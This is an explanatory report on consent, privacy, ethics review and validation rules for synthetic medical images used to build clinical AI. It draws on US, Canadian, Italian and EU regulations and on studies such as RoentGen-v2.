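# Governance of synthetic medical images: consent, privacy and validation rules for using generated patient images in clinical AI

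## Synthetic patient images and the rules they touch

A synthetic patient image is a medical image produced by a computer model or simulation rather than acquired from a patient. It can look like a chest X-ray, a CT slice or a photograph of a retina. Hospitals, universities and companies use these images to build and test clinical AI models, the diagnostic software that reads real scans. Most synthetic images come from a generator, a model trained on many real scans. Those scans are the source scans, and the people in them are the source patients.

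Synthetic patient images derive from images of real patients, which raises governance questions. Did anyone need the source patients' permission? Can a generated image be traced back to one of them, and if so, does health-data law apply to it? How can anyone know that software trained on generated images will work on real patients?

Regulators wrote much of their guidance on "synthetic data" with tables of records in mind, such as ages, diagnoses and blood results. In the UK, the medical device regulator (the MHRA) and the PHG Foundation, a health-policy think tank, convened an expert group on synthetic data. Its report, *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), excludes synthetic imaging data. It is therefore worth checking whether a rule or finding on synthetic data covers images before applying it to them.

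### One detector, from source scans to patients

Suppose a hospital holds tens of thousands of chest X-rays, each with a radiologist's report. Its researchers train an image generator on them and use it to make several hundred thousand new X-rays, some showing pneumonia. A company trains a pneumonia detector on the new X-rays, and other hospitals use the detector on their patients.

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) turned Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, into a chest X-ray generator named RoentGen-v2. They used 68,000 pairs of X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. To make new images, they put an age, a race and a sex in front of the summary of each real report in the training set, and varied all three. One patient's report could yield X-rays of Asian, Black,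 Hispanic and White patients of both sexes. Software checked whether each image matched the requested age, race and sex. The team dropped 58,558 of the 623,712 prompts because their images kept failing, which left 565,154 synthetic X-rays. They trained disease classifiers on these, with and without real X-rays, and tested the classifiers on more than 137,000 real X-rays from five institutions. They also released the images and the generator openly, so other developers can build on both without using the original scans.

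A developer can also train a classifier on synthetic images without getting data from a hospital. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (Peng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a pneumonia classifier trained only on chest X-rays made by Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator. On one set of real X-rays, it scored an AUROC of 0.877, against 0.908 for a classifier trained on the same number of real images, a difference that was not statistically significant. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The generated images needed cropping first because they had watermarks and odd fields of view. No one could name a source hospital for these images, because the generator learned from a broad mix of pictures and text. Peng and colleagues warn that its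 output may resemble public medical datasets that were in that mix, but an outsider can hardly identify the source patients or ask for their consent.

### How a computer makes a scan

Two designs account for most generators. A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. In training, the computer takes a source scan and adds a little random noise, then a little more, until only static remains. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, write one step of this as

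$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\beta_t$ is a small number that sets how much noise goes in. Each step fades the previous image slightly and covers it with fresh noise. A neural network learns to reverse the process one step at a time. To make a new X-ray, the computer starts from pure static and applies the learned reversal over and over, while a text prompt such as "right lower lobe pneumonia" steers the result.

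A generative adversarial network, or GAN, sets two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a string of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ looks at an image $x$ and estimates the probability that it is real. Training adjusts both on the same quantity:

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

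Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this sum by scoring source scans high and generated images low, and adjusts the generator to lower it by producing images that the discriminator scores as real. Only the discriminator receives the source scans, so the generator learns about them through the discriminator's scores.

According to Zhou and colleagues, GANs produce images quickly, but their training is unstable and their output tends to have too little variety, while diffusion models produce more varied images more slowly. Most published work still uses GANs. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 imaging studies from January 2020 to September 2025 and found GAN-based designs in 119 of them, with diffusion models becoming more common in recent years. Both types of model are trained to produce images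 that resemble their source scans, and either can memorise a particular scan, storing it well enough to reproduce it closely.

Physics-based simulation produces images without training a generative model. Elena Sizikova, a researcher at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described the steps for mammography in a talk that the consultancy Innolitics published as *FDA Grand Rounds on Synthetic Data* (2024). Researchers start with a digital model of a breast, compress it, insert a mass, and image the result with a simulated mammography machine. They choose the breast density, mass size and radiation dose, so they know exactly what is in every picture. Sizikova said that simulations can be slow to build and run, and that the results often look unrealistic. Images from generative models usually look better, but they can contain invented anatomy and reflect any biases in the source scans.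 Simulations built from physical and biological measurements also have few or no source patients, which removes most of the consent question and leaves only the question of quality.

Some images are only partly synthetic. SYNTHIA's *Lung Cancer* project, a European effort, is developing synthetic lung nodules. If such a nodule is placed in a real chest CT, everything outside it is still a real patient's anatomy. Peng and colleagues used Nano Banana to erase labels and side markers from real X-rays and kept the chest underneath. Images like these show a real patient even if the generator memorised nothing from its training data.

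### What developers want them for

Real scans are hard to get. In *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI*, a description of its research programme, the FDA attributes this to the cost of acquiring scans, safety limits (a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation), privacy restrictions and the rarity of some diseases. Synthetic images address these problems in four ways.

One use of synthetic images is data sharing. A hospital that cannot send its X-rays to a company may feel able to send generated ones. Moroianu and colleagues cite privacy regulation and institutional barriers as reasons why few teams manage to pool scans from many sites. Generated images are better to share than the original scans only if they do not expose the source patients.

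A more modest use of synthetic images is to enlarge a training set, which a hospital can do without sharing any images outside. An expert has to read a real X-ray before anyone can train on it, but a developer who asks a model for an X-ray showing pneumonia already has a label, though it may be wrong. When Moroianu and colleagues added synthetic X-rays to 66,000 real ones, the benefit levelled off at about 300,000. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez conclude from their review that synthetic images currently work better as a complement to real training data than as a replacement.

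Developers also want to use synthetic images to fill gaps in the archives for rare diseases and underrepresented groups of patients. The Boston training set had 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients, and RoentGen-v2 generated 97,903. For Hispanic patients, the numbers were 5,521 and 155,870. Anything the generator learned about how these patients' X-rays differ from other people's came mostly from the few thousand real scans, so each source patient in a small group has more influence than one in a large group.

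Testing a finished device is the most ambitious use of synthetic images. Sizikova described a project that feeds simulated CT scans of children to an AI model, which lets researchers check the model against a known truth without exposing a child to radiation. Developers can also create hard cases on purpose. When Peng and colleagues added a tiled pattern to retinal photographs, a model's confidence in the correct diagnosis dropped from 0.996 to 0.822. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that generated data could also bring new imaging devices to market in months rather than years. But mistakes matter more in testing than in training. A test on real patients can reveal that bad synthetic images spoiled a detector's training, but if the test images themselves are bad, the fault may go unnoticed until the detector is in use.

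### Which rules apply where

In the pneumonia detector example, the hospital's source scans are subject to confidentiality and ethics review. Confidentiality is the duty of doctors and hospitals not to disclose what they know about their patients. Ethics review requires approval from an independent committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. The committee ordinarily considers how a study affects participants' rights, safety, dignity and well-being, according to Nature's editorial *Synthetic data can benefit medical research* (2025). US hospitals must also follow HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, which gives them more freedom with de-identified data, meaning health information from which an approved method has removed the identifiers.

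Legal duties apply before any synthetic image exists. In the UK, *Governance considerations for the use of synthetic data* (Warren, 2024), a case study from the Health Research Authority and the data protection regulator, explains that making synthetic data from confidential patient information falls under the duty of confidentiality and data protection law, just as anonymising it would. The worked example uses lung cancer records, but the reasoning does not depend on the data's format and should also hold for a generator trained on X-rays.

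Data protection law can also apply to the generator and its output. In the EU and the UK, it covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person, but not anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed the distinction in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft expressly counts images as part of a person's "record". It also accepts that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. For example, a hospital may be able to identify the patients behind a set of extracts when the independent institute that receives them cannot. In *Synthetic health data, real regulatory challenge*, the PHG Foundation describes an "orthodox" approach among regulators. If personal data went into a generator, they presume that the model and its output are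 personal data too, until someone shows effective anonymisation. This account covers synthetic health data in general, not images specifically.

Device law applies at the last stage, to the clinical AI model. Software that diagnoses disease can legally be a medical device, and its maker must then satisfy a regulator that it is safe and works for its intended purpose. In the United States, that regulator is the FDA. Its nonbinding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers all kinds of AI devices, including those used in imaging. In it, the FDA asks makers who rely on synthetic data to explain why the data are fit for purpose.

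The rules therefore apply at different stages, with gaps between them. An ethics committee that approves the hospital's generator may never hear of the pneumonia detector. The company that trains the detector on downloaded images has no patients and may see no reason to consult a committee. A device regulator is mainly concerned with whether the detector works, rather than whether the people in the Boston archive would have agreed to help build it.

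### Two official definitions

Regulators define synthetic data slightly differently. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines them as data created wholly or partly by artificial means, such as statistical modelling or computer simulation. They generally mimic the structure and relationships of real patient data but, by the FDA's definition, contain no "real or specific information about individuals". The *Synthetic data* guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines them as artificial data generated by a model trained on real data to reproduce its patterns.

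The FDA's and ICO's definitions of synthetic data differ in two ways that matter for images. The FDA's includes physics-based simulation, while the ICO's excludes it by requiring real data to learn from, as does the Australian definition in Digital Health CRC's *Synthetic Health Data Governance Framework*. The FDA also defines synthetic data as containing no patient information, whereas the ICO says that whether the data are anonymous depends on whether anyone can infer the original personal information from them. The ICO's example is a table of emergency admissions, and its guidance does not mention images. The FDA's glossary mentions them in its entry on GANs.

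The FDA's clause is an assumption that does not fit some of the images above well. A real chest CT with a generated nodule is "partially generated" and contains real information about someone. Read literally, the definition would exclude a replica, a synthetic image so close to one source scan that it shows that patient's anatomy. Identifying a replica requires comparing it with the source scans, so a developer cannot use the definition to prove that a batch of images is safe. The glossary is educational and has no legal force, but the FDA repeated the wording in its 2025 draft guidance. Duke University's *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation* (2025) expresses doubt that everyone will settle on one definition and proposes defining synthetic data by what people use them for.

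There are three views on what the rules should be. Some institutions would exempt synthetic images, arguing that a generated X-ray shows no actual patient, so research on it is not research on people. Nature reports that some universities already waive ethics review on such grounds. Others would protect the patients whose scans trained the generator, because they believe these patients keep an interest in their privacy and a say over what others make from their scans. A third group would judge each set of images by whether it is good enough for the particular device it is meant to train or test.

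## The case for exempting generated images from ethics review

Ethics committees protect the people whom researchers study. Supporters of exemption argue that a generated chest X-ray has no such person behind it, so no patient is worse off if a researcher mislabels or loses it. On this view, reviewing research on such images protects nobody and delays the work, which does harm if the software being built would have caught somebody's pneumonia.

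Some institutions already act on this argument, though with records rather than scans. Nature reported in *AI-generated medical data can sidestep usual ethics review, universities say* (September 2025) that ethics review for studies on synthetic data had been waived at The Ottawa Hospital; CHEO, a children's hospital in Ottawa; Washington University in St. Louis; and Humanitas, a research hospital near Milan.

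Washington University's *MDClone*, an internal guide to the software that makes its synthetic records, states that the data contain no protected health information and that using them is therefore not human subject research. Randi Foraker, a researcher there, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data* that the data "no longer constitute human subjects data". The Ottawa Hospital's *FAQ* describes synthetic data to patients as "made-up data about made-up people".

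Khaled El Emam, who created CHEO's synthetic data platform, argues more carefully in CHEO Research Institute's *New synthetic data platform launches; seeking collaborators* (2023) that the risk of disclosing something about a patient "can be very small". Somebody has to measure a small risk, whereas there would be nothing to check if the people were simply made up.

### Whether the waivers reach images

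Washington University's *Levels of MDClone Data Accessibility and Pricing*, updated in August 2025, says the platform can take in only structured data from the medical record, not scans. It gives the example of a researcher who has explored synthetic records of knee reconstructions and now wants the patients' MRI scans, for which the researcher still needs IRB approval.

The Ottawa Hospital uses the same software, so its synthetic data presumably have the same limit. CHEO built its platform for electronic health records and combined research datasets. These examples do not set a precedent for exempting generated X-rays, but a hospital could apply the same reasoning to them because the legal definitions do not depend on whether the data are numbers or pictures.

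The Canadian hospitals' published positions have changed little since Nature's report. The Ottawa Hospital's FAQ, updated in November 2025, still describes the people in its synthetic data as made up. CHEO's ethics board revised its guidance a month later but did not mention synthetic data. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) now provides international guidance on reviewing AI studies.

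### The American argument, step by step

Most US ethics review rests on the Common Rule, a federal regulation for research that federal agencies conduct or support. Its key term is "human subject", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines as a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, or "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information". Medical records are private information, and they are identifiable if the investigator knows whose they are or can readily find out.

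If a researcher at the company that builds the pneumonia detector downloads half a million synthetic X-rays and nothing else, she has had no intervention or interaction with any patient. An X-ray that matches nobody cannot be identifiable information about a living individual. Even a replica of a real patient's X-ray would probably not count, because she has no archive to compare it with and no ready way to learn whose chest it shows. Her research therefore has no human subject, and the Common Rule does not require an ethics board to review it.

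This part of the argument is sound, but it depends less on the images being synthetic than its defenders suggest. The same definition also excludes real scans that nobody can readily trace to a patient. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), research on nonidentifiable private information is entirely outside the regulation. The regulation therefore applies no more to research on nonidentifiable real X-rays than to research on generated ones. Generated images may still have a practical advantage, since a hospital may share them more readily.

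The argument is much weaker for the hospital team that trains the generator. If the team's source scans carry names or record numbers, it is using identifiable private information about living patients, which the definition covers. Foraker's "no longer" describes the generator's output, and an anonymous output does not change what data the team used for training.

The verb "generates" creates a second difficulty. If the generator has memorised a scan and produces a replica that the team can match to a patient in its own archive, the team has arguably generated identifiable private information. The same image could therefore involve a human subject at the hospital, which can match it to a patient, but not at the company, which cannot.

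The hospital team has three possible ways out:

1. It can argue that its research is not "about" any particular patient, since a generator learns what chests look like in general. The point is unsettled. In 2022 HHS, the US health department, put the question to its advisory committee on research protections: do people whose identifiable information goes into AI research meet the "about whom" part of the definition? In 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed whether the Common Rule should cover such work as a matter for policymakers.
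2. It can use the exemption for secondary research that HIPAA already regulates. This usually leads back to a board, because HIPAA generally requires either the patient's authorization or a waiver from an IRB or privacy board.
3. It can strip the identifiers before training. Then neither the training nor the later use of the images involves a human subject, and possibly no committee ever looks at either.

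The University of Washington, in Seattle, has partly closed the third route. In August 2025, shortly before Nature's report, its human subjects office broadened its interpretation of "human subject", so some AI research on de-identified data at its medical school now needs review. The office made the change because AI may re-identify people, and its guidance mentions images as well as data. Two American universities have therefore interpreted the same sentence of federal regulation in opposite ways.

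The regulation allows for that. It requires federal agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years, and to assess which technologies can make nameless information identifiable. CenterWatch's *Key Ways AI is Impacting IRB Review* quotes the HHS advisory committee as saying that AI research exposes "the limits of the traditional concept of identifiability". If the agencies agreed, the exemption would shrink first for real nameless scans. Whether it also shrank for generated scans would depend on how often generators produce replicas.

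### The Canadian and Italian rules

Canadian hospitals follow a national research ethics policy, the TCPS 2. Under this policy, the CHEO Research Ethics Board's *Research Ethics Guidance* (2025) exempts research from review if it relies exclusively on the secondary use of anonymous information, and if neither linking the data nor publishing the results generates identifiable information.

The guidance defines "anonymous" information as information that never had identifiers, such as an anonymous survey, and "anonymized" information as information whose identifiers have been irrevocably removed. A synthetic X-ray fits neither definition well, because it never had a name attached but was generated from scans that did. The board advises researchers to consult it when in doubt, and a first project on generated images looks like such a case.

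Canadian rules on training the generator are clearer than American ones. Ontario's health privacy law allows researchers to use identifiable records without consent only under a plan that an ethics board has approved. The board must find, among other things, that the research cannot go ahead without the records and that the public interest in it outweighs the intrusion on privacy. CHEO Research Institute's *Guidelines, Procedures, Policies* also prohibits the hospital from releasing identifying information to outside researchers without the patient's express consent. A company therefore could not simply collect named scans and train the generator itself. An Ontario hospital that trained one on identifiable scans would need ethics review once, at the start, and any exemption would apply only after that.

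Humanitas works under EU data protection law, so its synthetic data are exempt only if they are anonymous. Two weeks after Nature's report, Italy adopted an AI law (Law 132 of 2025). Article 8 allows certain health researchers to process personal data to make synthetic data, after informing the patients. This provides a legal basis for making synthetic data but does not establish that a given batch of images is anonymous.

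### What a waiver buys

Johnathan Mack, a doctor at The Ottawa Hospital, gives the most concrete figure for time saved in MDClone's *Q&A with Dr. Johnathan Mack*. His team was studying anaemia in patients about to have surgery. They used synthetic records, without an ethics application, to find out which variables the hospital held and refine their request, and they had a dataset in four to six weeks. He estimates that the usual route would have taken at least four to six months. This is one project, described on the vendor's own website, and it involved records rather than images.

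Mack's figure also combines two savings, one from skipping ethics review and one from not waiting for someone to extract the data. Washington University's price list helps separate them. After IRB approval, most requests for structured records take another one to three weeks and cost about $150, while requests for scans and other unstructured data take seven to ten weeks and cost $750 to $1,500. A hospital could remove much of this delay by preparing a research archive of scans in advance, without exempting anyone from ethics review.

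The claim that generated data could bring imaging devices to market in months rather than years needs similar care. It appeared in a Healthcare in Europe article about a new statistical tool, from a collaboration led by Virginia Tech, for checking whether AI images are accurate enough for clinical trials. The promised speed depends on better validation, not on ethics waivers.

Sharing between hospitals is perhaps the stronger benefit. Maleki Golandouz and Lix (2026) point out in *Synthetic health data in Canada* that privacy laws restrict access to provincial health data for studies that span several Canadian provinces. Digital Health Discovery Platform's *Building a synthetic data network in Canada* describes a project to connect hospitals across the country through synthetic data instead. In Montreal, the research institute of the MUHC, McGill University's hospital network, arranged for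 its researchers to use synthetic data based on more than three million patients in Israel, after a short training course. These arrangements cover records, and the evidence for images is thinner. Health Imaging's *How AI-generated 'fake' X-rays can further medical research* reports on Finnish researchers whose synthetic X-rays made specialists look twice, and who hope such images will speed up AI research. That reaction is some evidence that the images are realistic, but it does not show that they helped hospitals share data faster.

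Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthetic Health Data* that rare diseases add to the appeal. SYNTHIA has highlighted a project that generates synthetic data on β-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. But each source patient in a small group has more influence on the generator, so the claim that a generated image is nobody's scan is weakest in the cases where the exemption would be most useful.

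Defenders also point to poorer countries, where hospitals may have few digitised scans and little money to label them. A research team there can download a public set such as RoentGen-v2's for free, and requiring a committee to approve the download would protect no local patient. But those X-rays derive from one Boston archive, so a detector trained on them may work better for Boston's patients and machines than for the team's own.

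### Nature's reply, and what defenders can answer

In an editorial the same month, Nature acknowledged the benefits in the title and added that "risks must be recognized". A hospital that waives review at every stage may lose the only routine check by someone outside the project on how the team treats its source patients.

*Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* (2025) also disputes that synthetic data are inherently free from ethical scrutiny, partly because source patients may never have agreed to this use of their scans. The EHDS is the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for sharing health data. In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) raise a separate concern for patients whose care involves models trained on such data. They warn of "synthetic trust", meaning unwarranted confidence in those models.

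Defenders reasonably answer the worry about future patients by arguing that device regulators, rather than ethics boards, should catch a bad pneumonia detector. Under the Common Rule's approval criteria (45 CFR 46.111), boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. Full review of the company's project would therefore leave the detector's accuracy in Manchester or Manila largely unexamined.

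Supporters' procedural argument is weaker for images than for records. Institutions with waivers often present synthetic data as a first look. The Ottawa Hospital Foundation (2023) describes researchers who use synthetic data to check that they are on the right track, then apply for the real data with the usual approvals. Mack adds that this first look makes the later ethics application better informed. This is sensible for a table of blood results, but synthetic X-rays that train a detector shape the finished product, and the team may never apply for the originals.

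On privacy, defenders can say that they test their output. The CHEO Research Institute states that its synthetic data correspond to no real individuals and that it runs rigorous privacy assessments to keep the risk of re-identification minimal. The assessments are the better argument, but they make the exemption conditional, because someone with access to the source scans has to run them before anyone else can rely on the result.

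Whether generated images need ethics review depends on where they came from. *Multimodal Sentiment and Emotion Analysis Framework for Personalized Health Coaching Messages* (2026) declared itself exempt because a language model had written all its data from hypothetical scenarios, with no patient messages involved. Physics-based simulations that use no patient scans have a similar claim to exemption. A generator trained on a hospital's archive does not, but the ethics committee of Ghent University Hospital set a workable precedent for such cases, though for text, when it reviewed *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*. A single protocol covered both generating the synthetic discharge letters and using them. A hospital could seek the same kind of review for a chest X-ray generator, and a company that later downloaded the images would not have to wait for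 a committee.

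## The case that source patients keep a say over generated images

A generated chest X-ray may not show a real person, but it exists only because a hospital scanned real patients. They accepted a small dose of radiation so that a doctor could look at their lungs. On this view, the hospital took on duties to them when it scanned them, and it still has those duties after a computer turns the scans into images with no names attached.

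A patient can be wronged even if her private information is never exposed. Suppose a woman would gladly help a university study pneumonia but objects to a company selling software built on her X-ray. If the hospital gave the company the X-ray without asking her, she would have a fair complaint. If the hospital instead trains an image generator on the X-ray and gives the company the generated images, her objection still seems to apply, because the company gets much of the same benefit and she is even less likely to find out.

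But nearly everything doctors know came from patients. A radiology textbook's account of pneumonia is based on thousands of people's scans, and nobody thinks those people should have a veto over the next edition. Anyone who defends the source patients' claim needs a reason to treat a generator differently. The best one available is that developers use synthetic X-rays in place of the archive, which they could not do with a textbook. The claim is therefore stronger the more fully the images replace the archive, and it is weak when the generator has learned little more than what lungs look like.

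### Consent to a scan and consent to a generator

Most source patients agreed to a scan for their own care, or at most to one study. The Boston patients whose scans were used for RoentGen-v2 did not agree to research, because the hospital's ethics board waived individual consent for an archive stripped of identifying information. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* notes that patients may also not have expected commercial use or transfers across borders. It argues that researchers should tell people how their data may be used, even in derived or non-identifiable forms.

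The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of ethics for medical research, supports part of this. According to the same review, the 2024 revision requires free and informed consent for the collection, storage and possible future use of "identifiable or re-identifiable data". Where fresh consent is impractical, an ethics committee has to approve the new use. A hospital's named scans are identifiable data, so the Declaration is relevant to training the generator. It is much less relevant to the generated images, unless somebody can trace one back to a patient.

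*Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare* quotes the World Health Organization's position that medical AI should not be used to experiment on people without valid informed consent, and that consent to care should cover the use of machine learning in diagnosis and treatment. This position protects the people whose X-rays the pneumonia detector will read, but it does not give the people in the Boston archive a say over the generator. The paper itself argues that synthetic data makes consent harder, especially for underserved groups, because the process is so opaque, though it acknowledges that nobody has thoroughly investigated the burden on these groups.

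The best reply is that hospitals have long anonymised records and let researchers use them without going back to each patient. If a hospital may share X-rays after removing the names, it is hard to see why it should need permission to share generated images, which are further removed from the patients. Asking would also be difficult because some patients have died or moved, and it could skew the archive because those who answer may differ from those who don't. The European Association of Urology made a similar complaint to European regulators in 2026, warning of a "possible huge loss of valuable data due to unnecessary re-consenting".

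This reply refutes the claim that a hospital must always get fresh consent, but it is weaker against the claim that patients should be told and allowed to refuse. People accepted anonymisation partly because it was supposed to remove the link to the patient, and a generator that produces replicas of source images has not removed it. A hospital can also put up a notice and honour refusals without collecting tens of thousands of signatures.

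### What European regulators would ask of the hospital

The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, adopted for public consultation in April 2026, contain the fullest official treatment of the reuse of personal data. They cover all personal data and include no worked example on scans or image generators. Their rules still apply to a hospital that trains a generator on identifiable X-rays, and they allow several alternatives to consent.

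The hospital first has to show that the project is genuinely scientific research. The Board proposes six factors:

- a methodical approach
- adherence to ethical standards
- results that others can verify
- independence
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to add to existing science or apply it in a new way

Commercial projects can qualify. One example in the draft is a generative AI start-up that studies bias with a university, submits to ethics review and publishes its results. A retailer that mines its sales data for marketing does not qualify. A company that trained an image generator in-house, published nothing and sold the output would need to explain why it should qualify.

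If the project counts as research, the law presumes that it is compatible with the purpose for which the hospital first took the scans. The hospital then doesn't have to pass a separate compatibility test, but it still needs a legal basis for the training. That basis could be consent, a public-interest task set out in law or, for a private body, a legitimate interest that outweighs the patients' interests. The EDPB expects that a hospital relying on public interest can often keep the same basis. A hospital that relied on consent to an earlier study may need a new one, because training a generator may go beyond what the patients agreed to.

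Health data need a further justification, either explicit consent or a European or national law that permits the research and sets safeguards. HRDPN, an Irish network on data protection in health research, explained in its response to the consultation that Irish rules require explicit consent, or a declaration from a special committee, as a safeguard on top of the European legal basis. A hospital in Dublin might therefore need its patients' consent, or the committee's declaration, to train a generator that a hospital in another member state could train under national law without consent.

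Under the draft, hospitals that do ask can seek "broad consent" to an area of research when nobody can yet name the projects. The area has to be reasonably clear, so "oncology" would qualify but "scientific research" would not. In the Board's example, a network of university hospitals asks patients at the time of treatment to let researchers use their records across a list of medical disciplines. An ethics committee reviews each project, the network publishes every project on a website, and after five years the hospitals have to ask again before adding new records.

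A radiology department could copy this model and mention image generators on the form. It is less clear whether an existing form already covers them. The EDPB would have the hospital assess whether the project fits patients' reasonable expectations, if possible after consulting groups that represent them, and seek separate consent if it doesn't. Somebody who agreed to "research on lung disease" in 2015 probably did not expect their images to be used to generate X-rays for sale. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* describes broad consent for this use as still controversial. The EDPB also wants hospitals to tell patients when a novel or untested technology changes the risks, a duty that could apply even where consent isn't needed.

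The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a plain-language summary of the draft, distinguishes consent to take part in a study, which is an ethical requirement, from consent as a legal basis for handling data. A patient's signature on a trial form may satisfy an ethics board without authorising the hospital to train a generator.

The draft mentions synthetic data only once, in a list of privacy-enhancing technologies that researchers might adopt as safeguards. So the Board sees synthetic data mainly as a way to protect source patients. But the draft also states that anonymising personal data is itself a use of personal data and needs a legal basis, even though data protection law may not cover the result. It would be hard to exempt training a generator from that reasoning. The hospital may be able to rely on its existing legal basis, provided the anonymisation and the earlier steps serve the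 same research.

### Confidentiality and the act of generation

A patient's claim can rest on confidentiality rather than on consent to research. Doctors owe this duty whatever form the patient signed, and training a generator means putting confidential scans into it. The UK's Health Research Authority takes this position in Warren's case study, and treats generating synthetic data like anonymisation. The resulting data may fall outside both confidentiality and data protection law if nobody can identify a patient from them.

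Data protection law covers only living people, but confidentiality also covers NHS patients who have died. A twenty-year hospital archive will contain many X-rays of people who have since died, and their scans remain confidential when used to train an image generator.

The case study recommends keeping some control even over the synthetic data generated from its lung cancer records. Only verified researchers would get access, under an agreement that forbids them to share the data, link them to other datasets or try to re-identify anyone. By contrast, anyone can download RoentGen-v2's images. The case study is not formal guidance, and the NHS service that publishes it warns that it does not represent the recommendations of the service's partner bodies or endorse synthetic data for developing medical devices or assessing their safety.

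A hospital can accept all of this and still deny that it needs anyone's permission, because having a duty of confidentiality is different from needing consent. In 1999 the English Court of Appeal held that pharmacists would not breach their patients' confidence by passing anonymised prescription data to a company called Source Informatics, because the scheme did not invade the patients' privacy. A court could well reason the same way if the hospital's own staff train the generator on its own computers and only anonymous images leave the building.

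Confidentiality therefore applies most strongly to who trains the generator and what it produces. A company whose engineers handle named scans is in a much weaker position than a hospital that keeps the scans in-house. A hospital that releases the generator without checking for replicas is also in a much weaker position, because a replica could disclose the information that the duty protects.

### Harm to people who were never scanned

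RoentGen-v2 generated about forty X-rays of Asian patients for every real one in its training set. If the generated images show disease in Asian patients incorrectly, a detector trained on them may miss pneumonia in people who were never patients in Boston. The harm would be the same even if every source patient had consented and the generated images exposed nobody's scan.

Koul and colleagues warn that overuse of synthetic data may propagate biases. Accurate images can also harm people. If a synthetic collection shows a small community with unusually high rates of a stigmatised disease, such as tuberculosis, an employer or insurer could hold that against any member of the community without knowing who was in the archive.

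The difficulty is greatest for Indigenous peoples, whose health data outsiders have often misused. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* points out that excluding them from the training data may make a model less accurate for them, while including them without community oversight may infringe their right to control their data. The review recommends consulting the community and applying the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP).

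European regulators recognise harm to groups, though not in connection with generated images. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) asks researchers to consider discrimination and stigmatisation, particularly for people in vulnerable groups, and possible effects on relatives. For genetic research on isolated populations, it recommends a community information campaign that covers risks to both the group and individuals. A hospital that trained a generator on scans from one small community could reasonably run a similar campaign.

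Defenders of exemption can reply that a misleading image is a quality problem, which permission does not fix, because a community can approve a generator that turns out to be bad. Testing the detector on real patients from that community would reveal the problem whether or not the community had given permission. It is also unclear who could speak for Asian patients in Boston, let alone for everyone whose X-ray the detector might read.

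This reply works well against misdiagnosis, but it does not help a community that objects to how accurate images are used, because those images would still pass a test of accuracy. The group argument is also in tension with the argument from individual consent. If members of a mistreated group have good reason to distrust hospitals and refuse more often, the generator will learn from even fewer of them, and its images of them may get worse. Asking each patient separately could therefore add to the harm to the group. The group argument instead supports collective oversight, such as a patient panel that helps decide which generators a hospital trains and on what terms.

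### Withdrawal after training

Research ethics normally lets people withdraw their consent. When a patient's X-ray has been used to train an image generator, her withdrawal has to cover the X-ray, the generator and the synthetic images. The hospital can easily delete the X-ray from its archive. Removing its influence from the trained generator is much harder, and the synthetic images may already be on other people's computers.

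The difficulty with the generator is easy to state. Write $A(D)$ for the generator that a training procedure $A$ produces from a set of source scans $D$. If a patient withdraws her scans $x$, removing them completely would mean replacing $A(D)$ with

$$A(D \setminus x)$$

which is the generator that the hospital would have had without her. The hospital cannot simply look up her contribution and delete it, because training spreads what the model learns across millions of numbers. The sure method is to train again from the start on everyone else's scans. The hospital would then have to discard the images from the old generator too, and ask anyone who had downloaded them to do the same.

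The law requires less. Under the EDPB draft, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, including training a generator. After a patient withdraws, the hospital must stop using her data on the basis of that consent, and must delete or anonymise them unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. Whether these duties extend to the generator depends on whether it counts as personal data.

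Researchers can also refuse a request for erasure if granting it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The Board wants them to use this exception sparingly. It considers a refusal hard to justify in a large dataset, where one person's data make little difference, and easier in a small one, where each person matters to the result. A hospital can therefore more easily refuse a patient with a rare disease, one of perhaps forty in the training set, than a patient with pneumonia, even though the first patient has more reason to worry that a generated image will replicate her own.

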